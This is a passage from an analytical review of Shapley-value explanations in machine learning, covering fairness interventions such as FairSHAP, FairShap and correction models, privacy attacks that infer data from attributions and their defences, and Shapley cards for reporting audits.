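| | Predictive parity gap | 0.0275 ± 0.0321 | 0.0474 ± 0.0319 |
| German Credit, sex | Sensitivity | 0.0785 ± 0.0211 | 0.0243 ± 0.0112 |
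| | Demographic parity gap | 0.0512 ± 0.0346 | 0.0301 ± 0.0347 |
| | True positive rate gap | 0.1287 ± 0.0590 | 0.1126 ± 0.0783 |
| | Predictive parity gap | 0.1341 ± 0.0486 | 0.1852 ± 0.1074 |

Sensitivity on German Credit falls by a large amount compared with the spread across folds, and the parity gap on Adult falls by almost twice the larger standard deviation. The other changes on German Credit, including the worse predictive parity, could easily be due to chance. Five folds also give only a rough idea of the spread. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) follows earlier work in averaging each method over 20 random splits.

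The overall pattern in FairSHAP's results is more persuasive than any single comparison. Sensitivity and the demographic parity gap fell in all seven tests, and accuracy never dropped by more than 0.9 percentage points. By contrast, *FairSelect* (2026), an evaluation on synthetic and clinical data, found that only a minority of runs with a single mitigation method improved fairness. The true positive rate gap fell in six of FairSHAP's tests but rose for COMPAS by race, from 0.1438 ± 0.0233 to 0.1568 ± 0.0343. The predictive parity gap rose in three tests.

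Some of the gains are very small. In three tests, the demographic parity gap fell by less than 0.01. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), a comparison of fairness methods across many datasets, treats a change of up to 0.01 as a sign that a method was ineffective. FairSHAP also edited little of the training data, changing 0.12% of it on Adult with sex as the protected attribute and 1.56% on German Credit.

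A rival method, which adjusts the other features to remove their correlation with the protected attribute, changed 99% of the Adult data. It cut the sensitivity to zero, but the parity gap rose slightly, from 0.1805 to 0.1824. An intervention can therefore fully meet FairSHAP's target without making the groups' outcomes more equal.

The researchers also tried two other types of model on German Credit and COMPAS. Sensitivity and the parity gap again fell in every case. Results for error rates were less stable. On German Credit, the true positive rate gap fell from 0.129 to 0.113 when they estimated the Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, but rose to 0.169 with a sampling estimator.

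### Separating the Shapley values from the matching

FairSHAP combines matching, Shapley values and retraining, so Zhu, Bian and You ran two ablations, which are tests that take out part of a method. In one, they replaced randomly chosen values with random values from the same column. In the other, they kept the matching and copied values from the matched records, but chose which values to copy at random. Both ablations made roughly as many edits as FairSHAP and retrained the model. The results below are for sex:

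| Data | Measure | Original | Random edits | Matched random edits | FairSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Sensitivity | 0.079 ± 0.021 | 0.071 ± 0.024 | 0.064 ± 0.018 | 0.024 ± 0.011 |
| | Parity gap | 0.051 ± 0.035 | 0.045 ± 0.011 | 0.071 ± 0.051 | 0.030 ± 0.035 |
| COMPAS | Sensitivity | 0.088 ± 0.006 | 0.090 ± 0.011 | 0.072 ± 0.006 | 0.063 ± 0.009 |
| | Parity gap | 0.155 ± 0.024 | 0.152 ± 0.011 | 0.154 ± 0.018 | 0.133 ± 0.041 |
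| Adult | Sensitivity | 0.032 ± 0.004 | 0.033 ± 0.002 | 0.028 ± 0.002 | 0.027 ± 0.005 |
| | Parity gap | 0.181 ± 0.007 | 0.184 ± 0.005 | 0.182 ± 0.008 | 0.156 ± 0.013 |

Random edits changed little, so retraining on slightly altered data doesn't explain FairSHAP's results. Matching explains some of them, since matched edits made without Shapley values achieved 27% of FairSHAP's reduction in sensitivity on German Credit, 64% on COMPAS, 88% on Adult, and 66% and 75% on the other two datasets. Shapley guidance therefore made a clear difference to sensitivity only on German Credit, the smallest dataset. Zhu, Bian and You also noticed that its advantage shrinks on large datasets. They suspect that one-hot encoding creates so many columns that it is hard to identify the important ones with Kernel SHAP.

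On the Adult dataset, the parity gap fell only when Shapley values guided the edits. This is the best evidence that the guidance helps with group fairness, but the theory doesn't explain it, because FairSHAP left the model about as sensitive to sex as the matched edits did.

The second ablation may also be too weak a baseline. FairSHAP never selects a feature whose value is the same in both records, because that feature is a null player. Random selection often would, since most one-hot columns contain 0 in both records. If those selections counted as edits, the ablation made fewer real changes than FairSHAP.

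A stronger test would compare FairSHAP with a method that replaces one value at a time, measures how the sensitivity changes and keeps only the edits that reduce it. This method needs one extra evaluation per feature and no Shapley values. In the example with interacting features, it would avoid FairSHAP's harmful edit, because replacing either value alone raises the sensitivity, but it would also miss the benefit of replacing both. Without such a comparison, the experiments show that choosing edits by their effect on sensitivity can beat choosing them at random, but not that the choice requires Shapley values.

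### Dropping and screening features

Zhu, Bian and You also compared FairSHAP with removing the protected attribute and retraining. When they removed race from COMPAS, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.1436 ± 0.0209 to 0.2069 ± 0.0128, and the true positive rate gap rose from 0.1438 to 0.2024. When they removed sex from the same dataset, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.1548 to 0.1075. On Adult, removing sex or race made little difference.

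The original model may have used race to offset a proxy for race, which would explain the result on race. Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2024), in *A preprocessing Shapley value-based approach to detect relevant and disparity prone features*, report that African American defendants in COMPAS have 4.24 prior offences on average and white defendants 2.29. Suppose two groups average 4 and 2 prior offences, and a model adds 0.10 to the predicted risk for each prior offence but subtracts 0.05 for everyone in the first group. The gap in average predicted risk is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. If the developer drops the group column and the weight on prior offences stays the same, the gap grows to 0.20, even though the new model has zero sensitivity to group membership.

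As the earlier example of the two employers showed, a developer can't tell from a feature's share what removing the feature would do, and has to measure the effect. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) proposes measuring it for every feature in turn. In that paper, fairness depends on how prediction errors are spread across groups, and removing a feature can improve or worsen it.

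Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte try to spot troublesome features before training a model. Their players are features, and a coalition's worth is the statistical dependence between its features and the recorded outcomes, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1. This measure can detect nonlinear relationships and handle several features together. In COMPAS, race alone is worth 0.081 and the number of prior offences 0.171, but together they are worth only 0.208, less than their sum of 0.252. Because the two overlap, prior offences may act as a proxy for race.

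The researchers then trained neural networks to see whether features with high shares also split people into groups with unequal accuracy. On Adult, the ranking of six features by share and their ranking by accuracy gap had a correlation of 0.94. On COMPAS the correlation was about 1, but for only three features (age category, race and sex), and two rankings of three items match by chance one time in six.

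Unequal accuracy is also only one kind of disparity. Sex had a very low share in COMPAS, and Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte concluded that it did not lead to disparities. In Zhu, Bian and You's models for the same dataset, the demographic parity gap was slightly larger for sex than for race. A developer who relied on the screening could therefore overlook sex. The calculation can also be slow. It took five hours on a laptop for Adult, which required 4,096 coalitions. Pelegrina and colleagues leave experts to decide what to do about the flagged features, and don't test whether acting on the flags makes a model fairer.

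### Adding a correction to an existing model

Begley and colleagues use Shapley values to explain an intervention instead of to choose it. They freeze the original model f and train a second model that adds a correction δ, so that the corrected prediction is f + δ. To keep this between 0 and 1, they apply the correction on the log-odds scale:

δ = σ(σ⁻¹(f) + d) − f

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into probabilities, and d is the output of the second model. If f = 0.30 and d = 0.5, the corrected prediction is 0.41 and δ is 0.11.

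Because Shapley values are additive, each feature's share of the gap in the corrected model is the sum of its shares for the original model f and the correction δ. For example, if marital status contributes 0.08 to the original gap and −0.06 through the correction, it contributes 0.02 to the final gap. A developer can compare the original gap, the correction and the final gap in the same units. On the Adult dataset, the accuracy shares showed that the correction gave up some of the predictive power of sex, marital status and relationship to reduce the gap.

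The Shapley values play no part in training the correction. For that, Begley and colleagues use existing fairness algorithms. One is adversarial: it trains the model against an opponent that tries to guess the protected attribute from the predictions. The other, known as the reductions approach, turns the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary training problems. The researchers compared applying each algorithm to a new model and to a correction. The table gives the best test accuracy, in per cent, among models whose demographic parity gap was no larger than the stated limit:

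| Method | Adult, 0.10 | Adult, 0.02 | COMPAS, 0.10 | COMPAS, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions, new model | 84.71 | 83.29 | 74.05 | 73.11 |
| Reductions, correction | 84.69 | 83.35 | 74.24 | 73.20 |
| Adversarial, new model | 84.65 | 83.18 | 75.19 | 74.15 |
| Adversarial, correction | 84.74 | 83.14 | 74.24 | 73.30 |
| Adjusting finished predictions | 84.69 | 83.32 | 74.81 | 74.24 |

Begley and colleagues conclude that corrections do not reduce accuracy. This holds on Adult, but on COMPAS the adversarial correction was almost a percentage point less accurate than a new model. The COMPAS test set has about 1,050 people, so the difference is about ten people and may be due to chance. Choosing the best result on the test set also overstates every method's performance. The simplest method, adjusting finished predictions, did about as well as the others, although it requires each person's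 protected attribute when making a decision.

The correction's clearest advantage is stability. When the equalised odds gap on Adult had to be at most 0.01, adversarial training of a new model produced one that gave everyone the same prediction, with 75.43% accuracy. The correction reached 83.53% because it started from a model that already worked. A developer can also use it on a model she can't retrain, such as one she can only query over a network.

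### Reweighting training records

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2024), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by Means of Instance-Level Data Re-weighting*, introduce FairShap, a different method from the similarly named FairSHAP. FairShap treats training records instead of features as the players, and its target is a fairness gap on a separate reference dataset. It reweights the records in training without changing their contents.

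FairShap calculates Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a person's outcome from the most similar training records, to avoid training a model for every subset of records. Suppose the classifier uses only the most similar record, and a reference applicant repaid her loan. Three training records, from most to least similar to her, show a repayment, a default and another repayment. Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1 because the classifier predicts her outcome correctly. The default has a negative value because adding it makes the prediction wrong when the first record is absent and the third is present.

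FairShap averages these values over the qualified members of each group in the reference data, then subtracts the privileged group's average from the disadvantaged group's. Records receive more weight when they do more to help the model recognise qualified members of the disadvantaged group. A second version also accounts for false positives.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver compared FairShap with two useful controls over 50 random splits of the data. Group weights, a much older method, give the same weight to everyone with the same protected attribute and outcome, so that the two become independent in the weighted data. In their version of Adult, a woman with a high income would count 2.19 times and a man with a high income 0.79 times. The other control uses Shapley values with accuracy as the target. The table shows the equalised odds gap, which here averages the gaps in true and false positive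 rates:

| Data | No weights | Group weights | Accuracy Shapley | FairShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.278 ± 0.003 | 0.001 ± 0.005 | 0.279 ± 0.003 | 0.001 ± 0.005 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.185 ± 0.020 | 0.123 ± 0.025 | 0.184 ± 0.018 | 0.002 ± 0.031 |
| German Credit, age | 0.345 ± 0.030 | 0.029 ± 0.026 | 0.313 ± 0.025 | 0.003 ± 0.013 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.199 ± 0.014 | 0.038 ± 0.014 | 0.198 ± 0.013 | 0.036 ± 0.020 |
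| COMPAS, race | 0.218 ± 0.013 | 0.007 ± 0.016 | 0.218 ± 0.013 | 0.004 ± 0.018 |

Shapley values computed for accuracy barely improved fairness, so it matters that the values target fairness. But group weights, which require only counting, matched FairShap on Adult and nearly matched it on COMPAS. FairShap had a large advantage only on German Credit with sex as the protected attribute, where accuracy fell from 69.7% to 68.6%.

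The reference data can matter as much as the target. In another experiment, a neural network learned to classify faces as male or female from a biased set of photographs, with a more balanced set as the reference. FairShap cut the gap between the rates at which the network recognised men and women from 0.26 to 0.03. Shapley values for accuracy, which don't target fairness, cut it to 0.09, about three-quarters of FairShap's reduction.

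Part of that improvement came from a drop in the network's success rate for men, from 89.6% to 81.3%, while the rate for women rose from 63.5% to 78.2%. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect for group weights, using simulated medical data with accurate outcomes. When a minority group had the higher rate of disease, reweighting made the model miss 6 percentage points more of that group's cases, or about 82 more cases per 10,000 members. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from this harm to the minority, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Zhu, Bian and You report gaps between groups but not each group's rates, so a smaller true positive rate gap in their results could mean that the new model recognises more qualified women or fewer qualified men.

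## What can attributions reveal about the people they describe?

Someone who sees the attributions in an explanation of a loan decision can sometimes infer the applicant's data, because the attributions are computed from those data. A lender might overlook this risk and share the explanation because it doesn't list the data themselves.

In a linear model with marginal fill-in, a feature's attribution is its weight times the person's value minus the average, or weight × (value − average). Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the predicted probability of repayment for each year of age, and the average age in the background data is 40. An applicant whose age has an attribution of 0.25 must be 0.25/0.01 = 25 years older than average, so she is 65.

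Rounding the attribution to two decimals would hardly protect her, since it would still place her age between 64.5 and 65.5. With a weight of 0.001 per year, the same rounding would leave a range of ten years. Features with a strong effect on the prediction are therefore easier to recover. Yes-or-no features can be recovered from even less precise attributions. If half of the people in the background data are men and the model adds 0.08 for men, every man gets +0.04 and every woman −0.04, so the sign alone reveals a person's sex.

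The observer must know the weight and the average, but these needn't be public. The attribution is a straight-line function of age, so two customers of different ages can work out both numbers by comparing their reports. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that Toma and Kikuchi showed that exact Shapley values for a linear regression let an observer reconstruct the private record without error. For other models, they found the risk depended on the model and the method of reconstruction.

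### Interactions and conditional fill-in

In a nonlinear model, several values of a feature can produce the same attribution. For the earlier model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², an attribution of +1 could mean x is 0 or 2. Interactions add to the ambiguity because a feature's attribution then also depends on the values of other features. In the earlier model that multiplies two features, attributions of 5 and 5 fit any pair of values whose product is 10. But an observer who knows one value is 2 can conclude that the other is 5.

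Conditional fill-in makes the inference harder in one respect, because the observer needs to know how the features are related. It can also disclose more. In the hiring example, where the model uses only club membership (B) and ignores the protected attribute (A), the four kinds of applicant get these attributions:

| Applicant | Marginal: A, B | Conditional: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 |
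| A = 1, B = 0 | 0, −0.5 | 0.2, −0.7 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0, 0.5 | −0.2, 0.7 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0, −0.5 | −0.2, −0.3 |

The marginal attributions reveal only who is a club member, which the employer's decision already shows. The conditional attributions reveal A with certainty, even though the model never uses it. Deleting A's attribution from the report wouldn't hide A, because the four figures for B are all different.

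### Tests on three explanation services

In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) tested whether an observer could recover private data from the explanations of more complicated models. They trained neural networks, support vector machines and two kinds of tree ensemble on six real datasets, including census and credit records. They deployed these models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and ran IBM's explanation software on their own machine.

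They assumed that the observer has someone's attributions but not her data, and can submit other records to the same service and see the attributions for those records. In the first setting, the observer also has data from the same population, as a rival bank might. With 100 submitted records, the observer estimated her feature values with an average error of 10% of a feature's range, which would be six years if ages ran from 20 to 80. For a neural network trained on the Adult census data, the error was 7.7%, compared with 19.3% for values drawn at random from the population.

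In the second setting, the observer has no such data. Luo and colleagues report recovering at least 30% of the features with an average error of 14%. With 100 submitted records, the proportion recovered was 28% for a random forest on hospital data and 95% for a neural network on insurance data. The method gives no estimate for a feature when its candidate values are too far apart, so the 14% error covers only the features it did estimate.

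As in the linear example, influential features were easier to recover. In a synthetic dataset with three informative features and nine columns of noise, the recovery errors were 4% to 6% for the informative features and 12% to 13% for the noise. Tree ensembles generally protected the data better than neural networks, though not completely.

In 2024, Luo and colleagues withdrew a theorem from the paper because its proof contained an error. They replaced it with the observation that they had never seen two different records produce the same set of attributions in their experiments, and they now say this need not hold for every model. The measured errors don't depend on the theorem, which mainly motivated the method.

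The paper also contains a more general argument that useful attributions must disclose something. If σₛ² is the variance of a feature's attributions across people and σₑ² is the variance due to sampling error, the information that an attribution carries about the feature is

I = ½ log₂(σₛ² / σₑ²)

This is zero only if the attributions vary no more than the sampling error does, in which case they explain nothing. If their variance is four times that of the sampling error, it is one bit, the amount needed to answer an evenly split yes-or-no question. The formula assumes normal distributions, and that attributions vary only with the feature's own value and sampling error. It is therefore wrong for models with interactions, where a feature's attribution also depends on the person's other features.

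### Inferring protected attributes through proxies

Removing a protected attribute from a model doesn't necessarily keep it private. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) tested whether an observer could infer race and sex from the explanations of neural networks. It compared models that used these attributes with models that didn't. The observer again had a sample from the same population, this time including each person's race and sex.

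GradientSHAP is the only one of their four explanation methods that approximates Shapley values. The table compares its F1 scores with those of an earlier method that infers the attribute from the model's predictions alone. F1 combines precision (the share of positive guesses that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that the observer finds), and a perfect score is 1.

| Data | Attribute | Used: predictions | Used: attributions | Withheld: predictions | Withheld: attributions |
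|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Race | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Census | Sex | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS | Sex | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Law school | Race | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Law school | Sex | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Credit | Race | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Credit | Sex | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Attributions disclosed more than predictions in six of the eight cases where the model used the protected attribute, but less in six of the eight where it didn't. Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations are the greater risk in both situations, and Oksuz and colleagues repeat this conclusion. For GradientSHAP, the figures support it only when the protected attribute is an input.

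An observer may also be able to reach some of the high scores with little inference. If 70% of people belong to the positive class, an observer who answers "yes" for everyone has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.82. The results for race in the credit data are similar, with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.95. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing such results with what an observer could guess from the sizes of the groups.

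Duddu and Boutet argue that proxies allow withheld attributes to be inferred, but they also report that race and sex correlate only weakly, on average, with the other features, and they take this as a sign that the models memorise private information. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, find similarly low averages and conclude that correlation can't explain the inference. Neither conclusion follows, because positive correlations (such as "husband" with being male) and negative ones (such as "wife" with being male) cancel in an average.

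Attributions can in principle reveal a withheld attribute even when predictions contain no information about it, as in Mougan and colleagues' example of two groups with the same distribution of total scores but different strengths.

### Risks to training records and to the model

The attacks covered so far concern the person whose prediction is being explained, who is at risk even if her data were never used in training. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, describes this kind of attack as more serious than attacks on training records because it affects a system's current users.

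Oksuz and colleagues distinguish this risk from two others. One is membership inference, where an observer works out whether someone's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if the developer trained the model only on patients of an addiction clinic. The inference is possible because models often behave differently on their training records, and explanations can reflect the difference.

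Most of the evidence on membership comes from images and from explanations other than Shapley values. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and others that attacked an image classifier using seven explanation methods, including SHAP. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 non-members, the attack correctly identified 22 to 37 of every 1,000 members. The attack exposes a few people with high confidence, a risk that would look minor if averaged over everyone.

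Attributions can also expose the model, which a company may want to keep secret. In the linear example, a customer who knows her age is 65, the average age is 40 and her attribution for age is 0.25 can calculate that the weight on age is 0.01. For more complicated models, attributions can show an outsider which features to vary when building a copy.

Attributions can also expose the background data. With single-baseline fill-in, a linear model's attribution for a feature is the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the baseline's. If the baseline is a real customer's record, someone who knows the weights and her own data can work out that customer's data from her attributions.

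The main gap in this evidence is that many studies don't isolate what the explanation adds to the attack. Oksuz and colleagues say studies should compare the same attack with and without the explanation, keeping the observer's other knowledge and number of queries fixed. Studies often introduce a new search method or a stronger attack model along with the explanation. In Liu's experiment, a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations can't account for all of the improvement.

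### Noise, coarser values and shorter reports

The simplest defence is to add random noise to the attributions. In the linear example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would give an estimate of age a standard error of five years. The noise would also make the explanation less accurate. If two features' true attributions differ by 0.05 and each gets independent noise of this size, they will appear in the wrong order 24% of the time. If the service adds fresh noise to each new copy of a report, someone could average 25 copies to reduce the standard error from five years to one.

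Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, compared adding noise with two other defences, reporting coarser values and reporting fewer features. They tested all three on five datasets against an observer who had no data from the same population. Noise was the most effective, but at low and medium strengths it changed the feature ranking much more than the alternatives.

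The other two defences made a clear difference only when they were very strong. At the strongest settings, the researchers removed 90% of the features or cut the number of distinct attribution values to a tenth of the number of features, which would leave only one or two distinct values for the 14 features in the census data. Lin and colleagues suggest medium strength as a compromise, although in their own results coarser values and shorter reports gave little protection at that level.

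These defences are weaker still against an observer who has data from the same population. Luo and colleagues found that limiting each attribution to 5, 10 or 20 different values had little effect on such an observer. Five possible values for each of 14 features still allow about 6.1 billion different reports, so two people will rarely get the same one. Reporting fewer features limits how many feature values an observer can recover but doesn't make those values harder to infer. On the census data, the observer's average error was 8.2% when the report covered the most important fifth of the features and 9.1% when it covered all of them.

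Adding noise can even make it easier to tell whether a record was in the training data (membership inference). Lin and colleagues found this on some datasets when they treated training records as the players, so that each record received a share of the model's accuracy. These results may not carry over to feature attributions, but they show that a defence against one risk can worsen another.

### Private training and entropy regularisation

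Developers can also change the model instead of the report. Differentially private training limits how much any one training record can affect the result. A smaller privacy parameter, ε, gives stronger protection. When ε is 1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a small extra allowance.

Allana and colleagues tested private training, synthetic training data and noisy explanations against attribute inference. They used four explanation methods, including SHAP, and the best defence reduced the risk by 49%. Private training came at a heavy cost in accuracy. The table compares test accuracy, in per cent, with the result of always predicting the more common outcome, calculated from the outcome counts they give for each dataset:

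| Data | Always the common outcome | Ordinary training | Private training, ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.9 | 84.6 | 76.1 |
| Credit | 77.9 | 75.1 | 63.4 |
| COMPAS | 63.5 | 75.8 | 63.3 |
| Hospital | 50.0 | 56.5 | 50.2 |

The private model did not clearly beat the constant prediction on any dataset. If its explanations reveal less, this may be because the model has learned very little. Better tuning might help, since the ordinary model for the credit data also did worse than a constant prediction.

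Even a good private model wouldn't protect the person in the linear example because, as Oksuz and colleagues stress, the guarantee covers training records, and her attribution comes from data she submitted later. Luo and colleagues argue that a similar guarantee for individual explanations would defeat the purpose of explaining, because any two people would have to receive almost indistinguishable reports.

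Another approach is entropy regularisation, which trains a model to spread its attributions more evenly across features. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, applied it to models that forecast electricity use in three UK homes. They were concerned that explanations dominated by a kettle or television could reveal a household's routines. Prediction error was 11% and 12% higher than an ordinary model's in two homes and 15% lower in the third.

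The benefits are less certain. Entropy, the measure of evenness, rose from 5.34 to 6.22 in one home but barely changed in the other two. Feature rankings also became less similar between training and test records, which Sharma and colleagues interpret as a lower risk of membership inference. They didn't measure how often an observer could recover private information, and their results table has no measure of how faithful the explanations were.

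In the linear example, an observer who knows the weights and averages can calculate age and income from their attributions even when the attributions are equal, such as 0.25 each. The method may make a household's habits less obvious, but it doesn't generally hide the data behind an attribution.

### Restricting access

Access controls don't alter the attributions shown to people who are entitled to see them. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data, with encryption, limited permissions and deletion after a set period. This is sensible because some attacks require access to another person's report. But these controls don't protect against an attacker who is entitled to see the report, and the review proposes them without experimental results for explanation attacks.

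Limiting the number of queries is less promising. Luo and colleagues needed only 100 submitted records, and increasing this to 1,600 reduced the errors by 3 to 5 percentage points for a neural network on the credit data. Several people could also pool their queries to get around a limit. Protecting predictions alone isn't enough either. When Liu and others tested a defence that alters only the model's confidence scores, membership attacks using explanations still had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89.

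### The conflict with fairness audits

Fairness audits often need the information that these defences hide. To divide a gap between men and women among features, an auditor has to know each person's sex, even if the model doesn't use it. She may also need individual attributions to find proxies for sex. Luo and colleagues note that companies may send explanations to outside providers to check for bias, and may leave them unencrypted because they underestimate how sensitive the explanations are. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (2024) cites work by Ferry and others on the relationship between interpretability, fairness and privacy in decisions such as college admissions and credit scoring.

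The conflict is especially direct for the equal-treatment test described earlier, because its "inspector" model guesses people's groups from their attributions, which is the same calculation as attribute inference. In the hiring example, the inspector's AUC of 0.90 is evidence for the auditor that the groups have different attributions, but it also measures how well a snoop could infer the protected attribute. A defence that reduced the AUC to 0.5 by altering the reports would let the employer pass the test without changing any hiring decisions.

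Dividing a gap between groups among features is easier to reconcile with privacy, because the auditor needs only averages. Suppose the service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every attribution, and the audit covers 500 men and 500 women. The noise would make individual explanations much less reliable but barely affect the audit, because it mostly cancels out in the averages, leaving a standard error of only 0.003 in a feature's share of the gap.

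Coarser values can be worse for an audit even if they look less disruptive. In the example where men get +0.04 for sex and women −0.04, sex accounts for 0.08 of the gap. Rounding to one decimal place turns these attributions into zero, so the contribution disappears. Reporting only the most important features could remove it too. Entropy regularisation could reduce the apparent share of a protected attribute by encouraging the model to rely on proxies as well.

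Sharma and colleagues cite a finding by Suriyakumar and others that, in clinical prediction, training a model with differential privacy can disproportionately affect some demographic groups. An auditor should therefore examine the private model that the company uses, since an audit of a version trained without differential privacy could miss a disparity that the private training introduced.

A company can reduce the exposure by letting an auditor analyse individual records on the company's systems and take away only group averages. But averages can still reveal personal data when groups are small. If one report gives the average attribution of age for ten women and the next gives it for nine of them, a reader can work out the two totals, subtract them to find the tenth woman's attribution and, with the linear model, calculate her age.

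## What should an audit report about the game it used?

If an audit reports only that the protected attribute has a Shapley value of 0.2, readers can't tell what the number means. In the hiring example, the statement is true with conditional fill-in and false with marginal fill-in. Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value without its value function "an underdetermined quantity". Pliatsika argues in her 2026 position paper that stating the value function isn't enough, and that analysts should also state who is asking and what they want to know.

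### One rejection, two explanations

Her main example is a made-up talent contest. A model sorts applicants into "no", "maybe" and "yes" using their gender and their scores for muscle mass and height. Applicants with muscle scores above 100 get a "yes", and those with scores of 50 or less get a "no". In between, every man gets a "maybe", but a woman gets one only if her height score is above 50. One woman scores 91 for muscle and 47 for height, so she gets a "no".

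With SHAP's usual settings, which compare her with everybody, muscle mass gets the largest attribution. But her agent wants to know why she wasn't a "maybe". To answer this, Pliatsika changes the target to whether the outcome is "maybe", and the background data to people who got that outcome. Muscle mass then contributes nothing, and gender gets the largest attribution. Calculated directly from the contest's rules and the distributions behind the data, the attributions are about −0.57 for gender and −0.43 for height. An investigator who saw only the first explanation might not examine gender closely, even though both explanations concern the same woman and the same model.

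### The fields of a Shapley card

Pliatsika's remedy is a Shapley card, a short form with eight fields that accompanies the attributions. It lists the context (the purpose of the explanation) first, followed by the person or people being explained and the model with its inputs.

An audit should also report the target and the background data, which are easy to confuse when both involve the same outcome. In the contest, the background data supply the muscle, height and gender values that replace the woman's own, and the target determines whether the resulting record counts as a success.

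The card then lists the fill-in rule and the players, including any columns the analyst merged or left out. The last field records whether the attributions are estimates, how the software produced them and how large the error is likely to be.

### Two cards for the hiring example

The cards below are for two auditors of the employer who invites only club members (B = 1). One auditor wants to know whether the model uses the protected attribute A directly, and the other whether its outputs carry information about A.

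| Field | Direct use | Information about A |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Does the model use A? | Do the outputs carry information about A? |
| People explained | All 1,000 applicants, one by one | The same |
| Model | The employer's model, with inputs A and B | The same |
| Target | The output: 1 for an invitation, 0 for none | The same |
| Background data | All 1,000 applicants | The same |
| Players | A and B | The same |
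| Fill-in rule | Marginal | Conditional, from applicants who match on the known features |
| Approximation and error | None: all four coalitions, all records | None for these applicants; about ±0.01 for A if they are a random sample of a larger pool |
| Attribution of A | 0 for everyone | +0.2 if A = 1, −0.2 if A = 0 |
| Invited applicant with A = 1: A, B | 0, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 |

Both reports are correct, and a reader can check that they describe the same model. Write f(a, b) for the output when A = a and B = b. For the invited applicant, f(1, 1) = 1, and the Shapley formula for two players gives

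φ_A − φ_B = v(A) − v(B)

With marginal fill-in, half of the values drawn for the absent feature differ from hers, so the right-hand side is 0.5 × [f(1, 0) − f(0, 1)]. The left-hand side is 0 − 0.5, so f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) = −1. With conditional fill-in, a tenth of the values differ from hers, so the right-hand side is 0.1 × [f(1, 0) − f(0, 1)]. The left-hand side is 0.2 − 0.3, so f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) is again −1.

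If outputs must lie between 0 and 1, then f(1, 0) = 0 and f(0, 1) = 1. Her attributions add up to 0.5 in both reports, so the average output is 0.5 and f(0, 0) must be 0. Either card therefore leads to a model that invites only members.

If an audit doesn't state the fill-in rule, a reader could mistake 0.2 and 0.3 for marginal attributions and calculate that a club member with A = 0 scores at most 0.6, when the true score is 1. She would then wrongly accuse the employer of using A directly.

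### What explanation cards add

One applicant's attributions reveal the whole model here because the model is tiny. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask when an explanation reveals anything about a model beyond its prediction. They start with all models of some type that give the person the same prediction, then keep those that also give the same attributions. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the starting set. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit random labels.

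By this definition, SHAP with marginal fill-in is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A person's attributions depend on the model's average prediction and on its outputs for records that share at least one value with hers. If features are continuous, almost nobody else shares her exact income or blood pressure. A deep enough tree can therefore give those records the outputs that produce her attributions, and treat everyone else in almost any way. If depth is limited, each split affects many people, and SHAP becomes informative.

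The proof assumes continuous features, so it doesn't cover the hiring model, where half of the applicants share each value of A. But it raises a serious concern about deep models that use income, age and debt. A Shapley card can't fix this problem, because describing the game completely doesn't make the attributions more informative.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose adding evidence about how the model behaves for inputs close to the person's. In their example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease, and a 43-year-old patient's age has an attribution of −0.22. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar attributions, or that this patient's predicted risk would rise with age because older patients have higher attributions for age.

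The second assumption fails for one patient in their data. Among the 50 most similar patients, the attribution of age rises with age, but the patient's own predicted risk falls when only age increases, because the attributions of other features change too. The card plots the attributions of those 50 patients, with upper and lower limits for how the prediction changes when only age varies. If the limits are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the plot as the effect of age.

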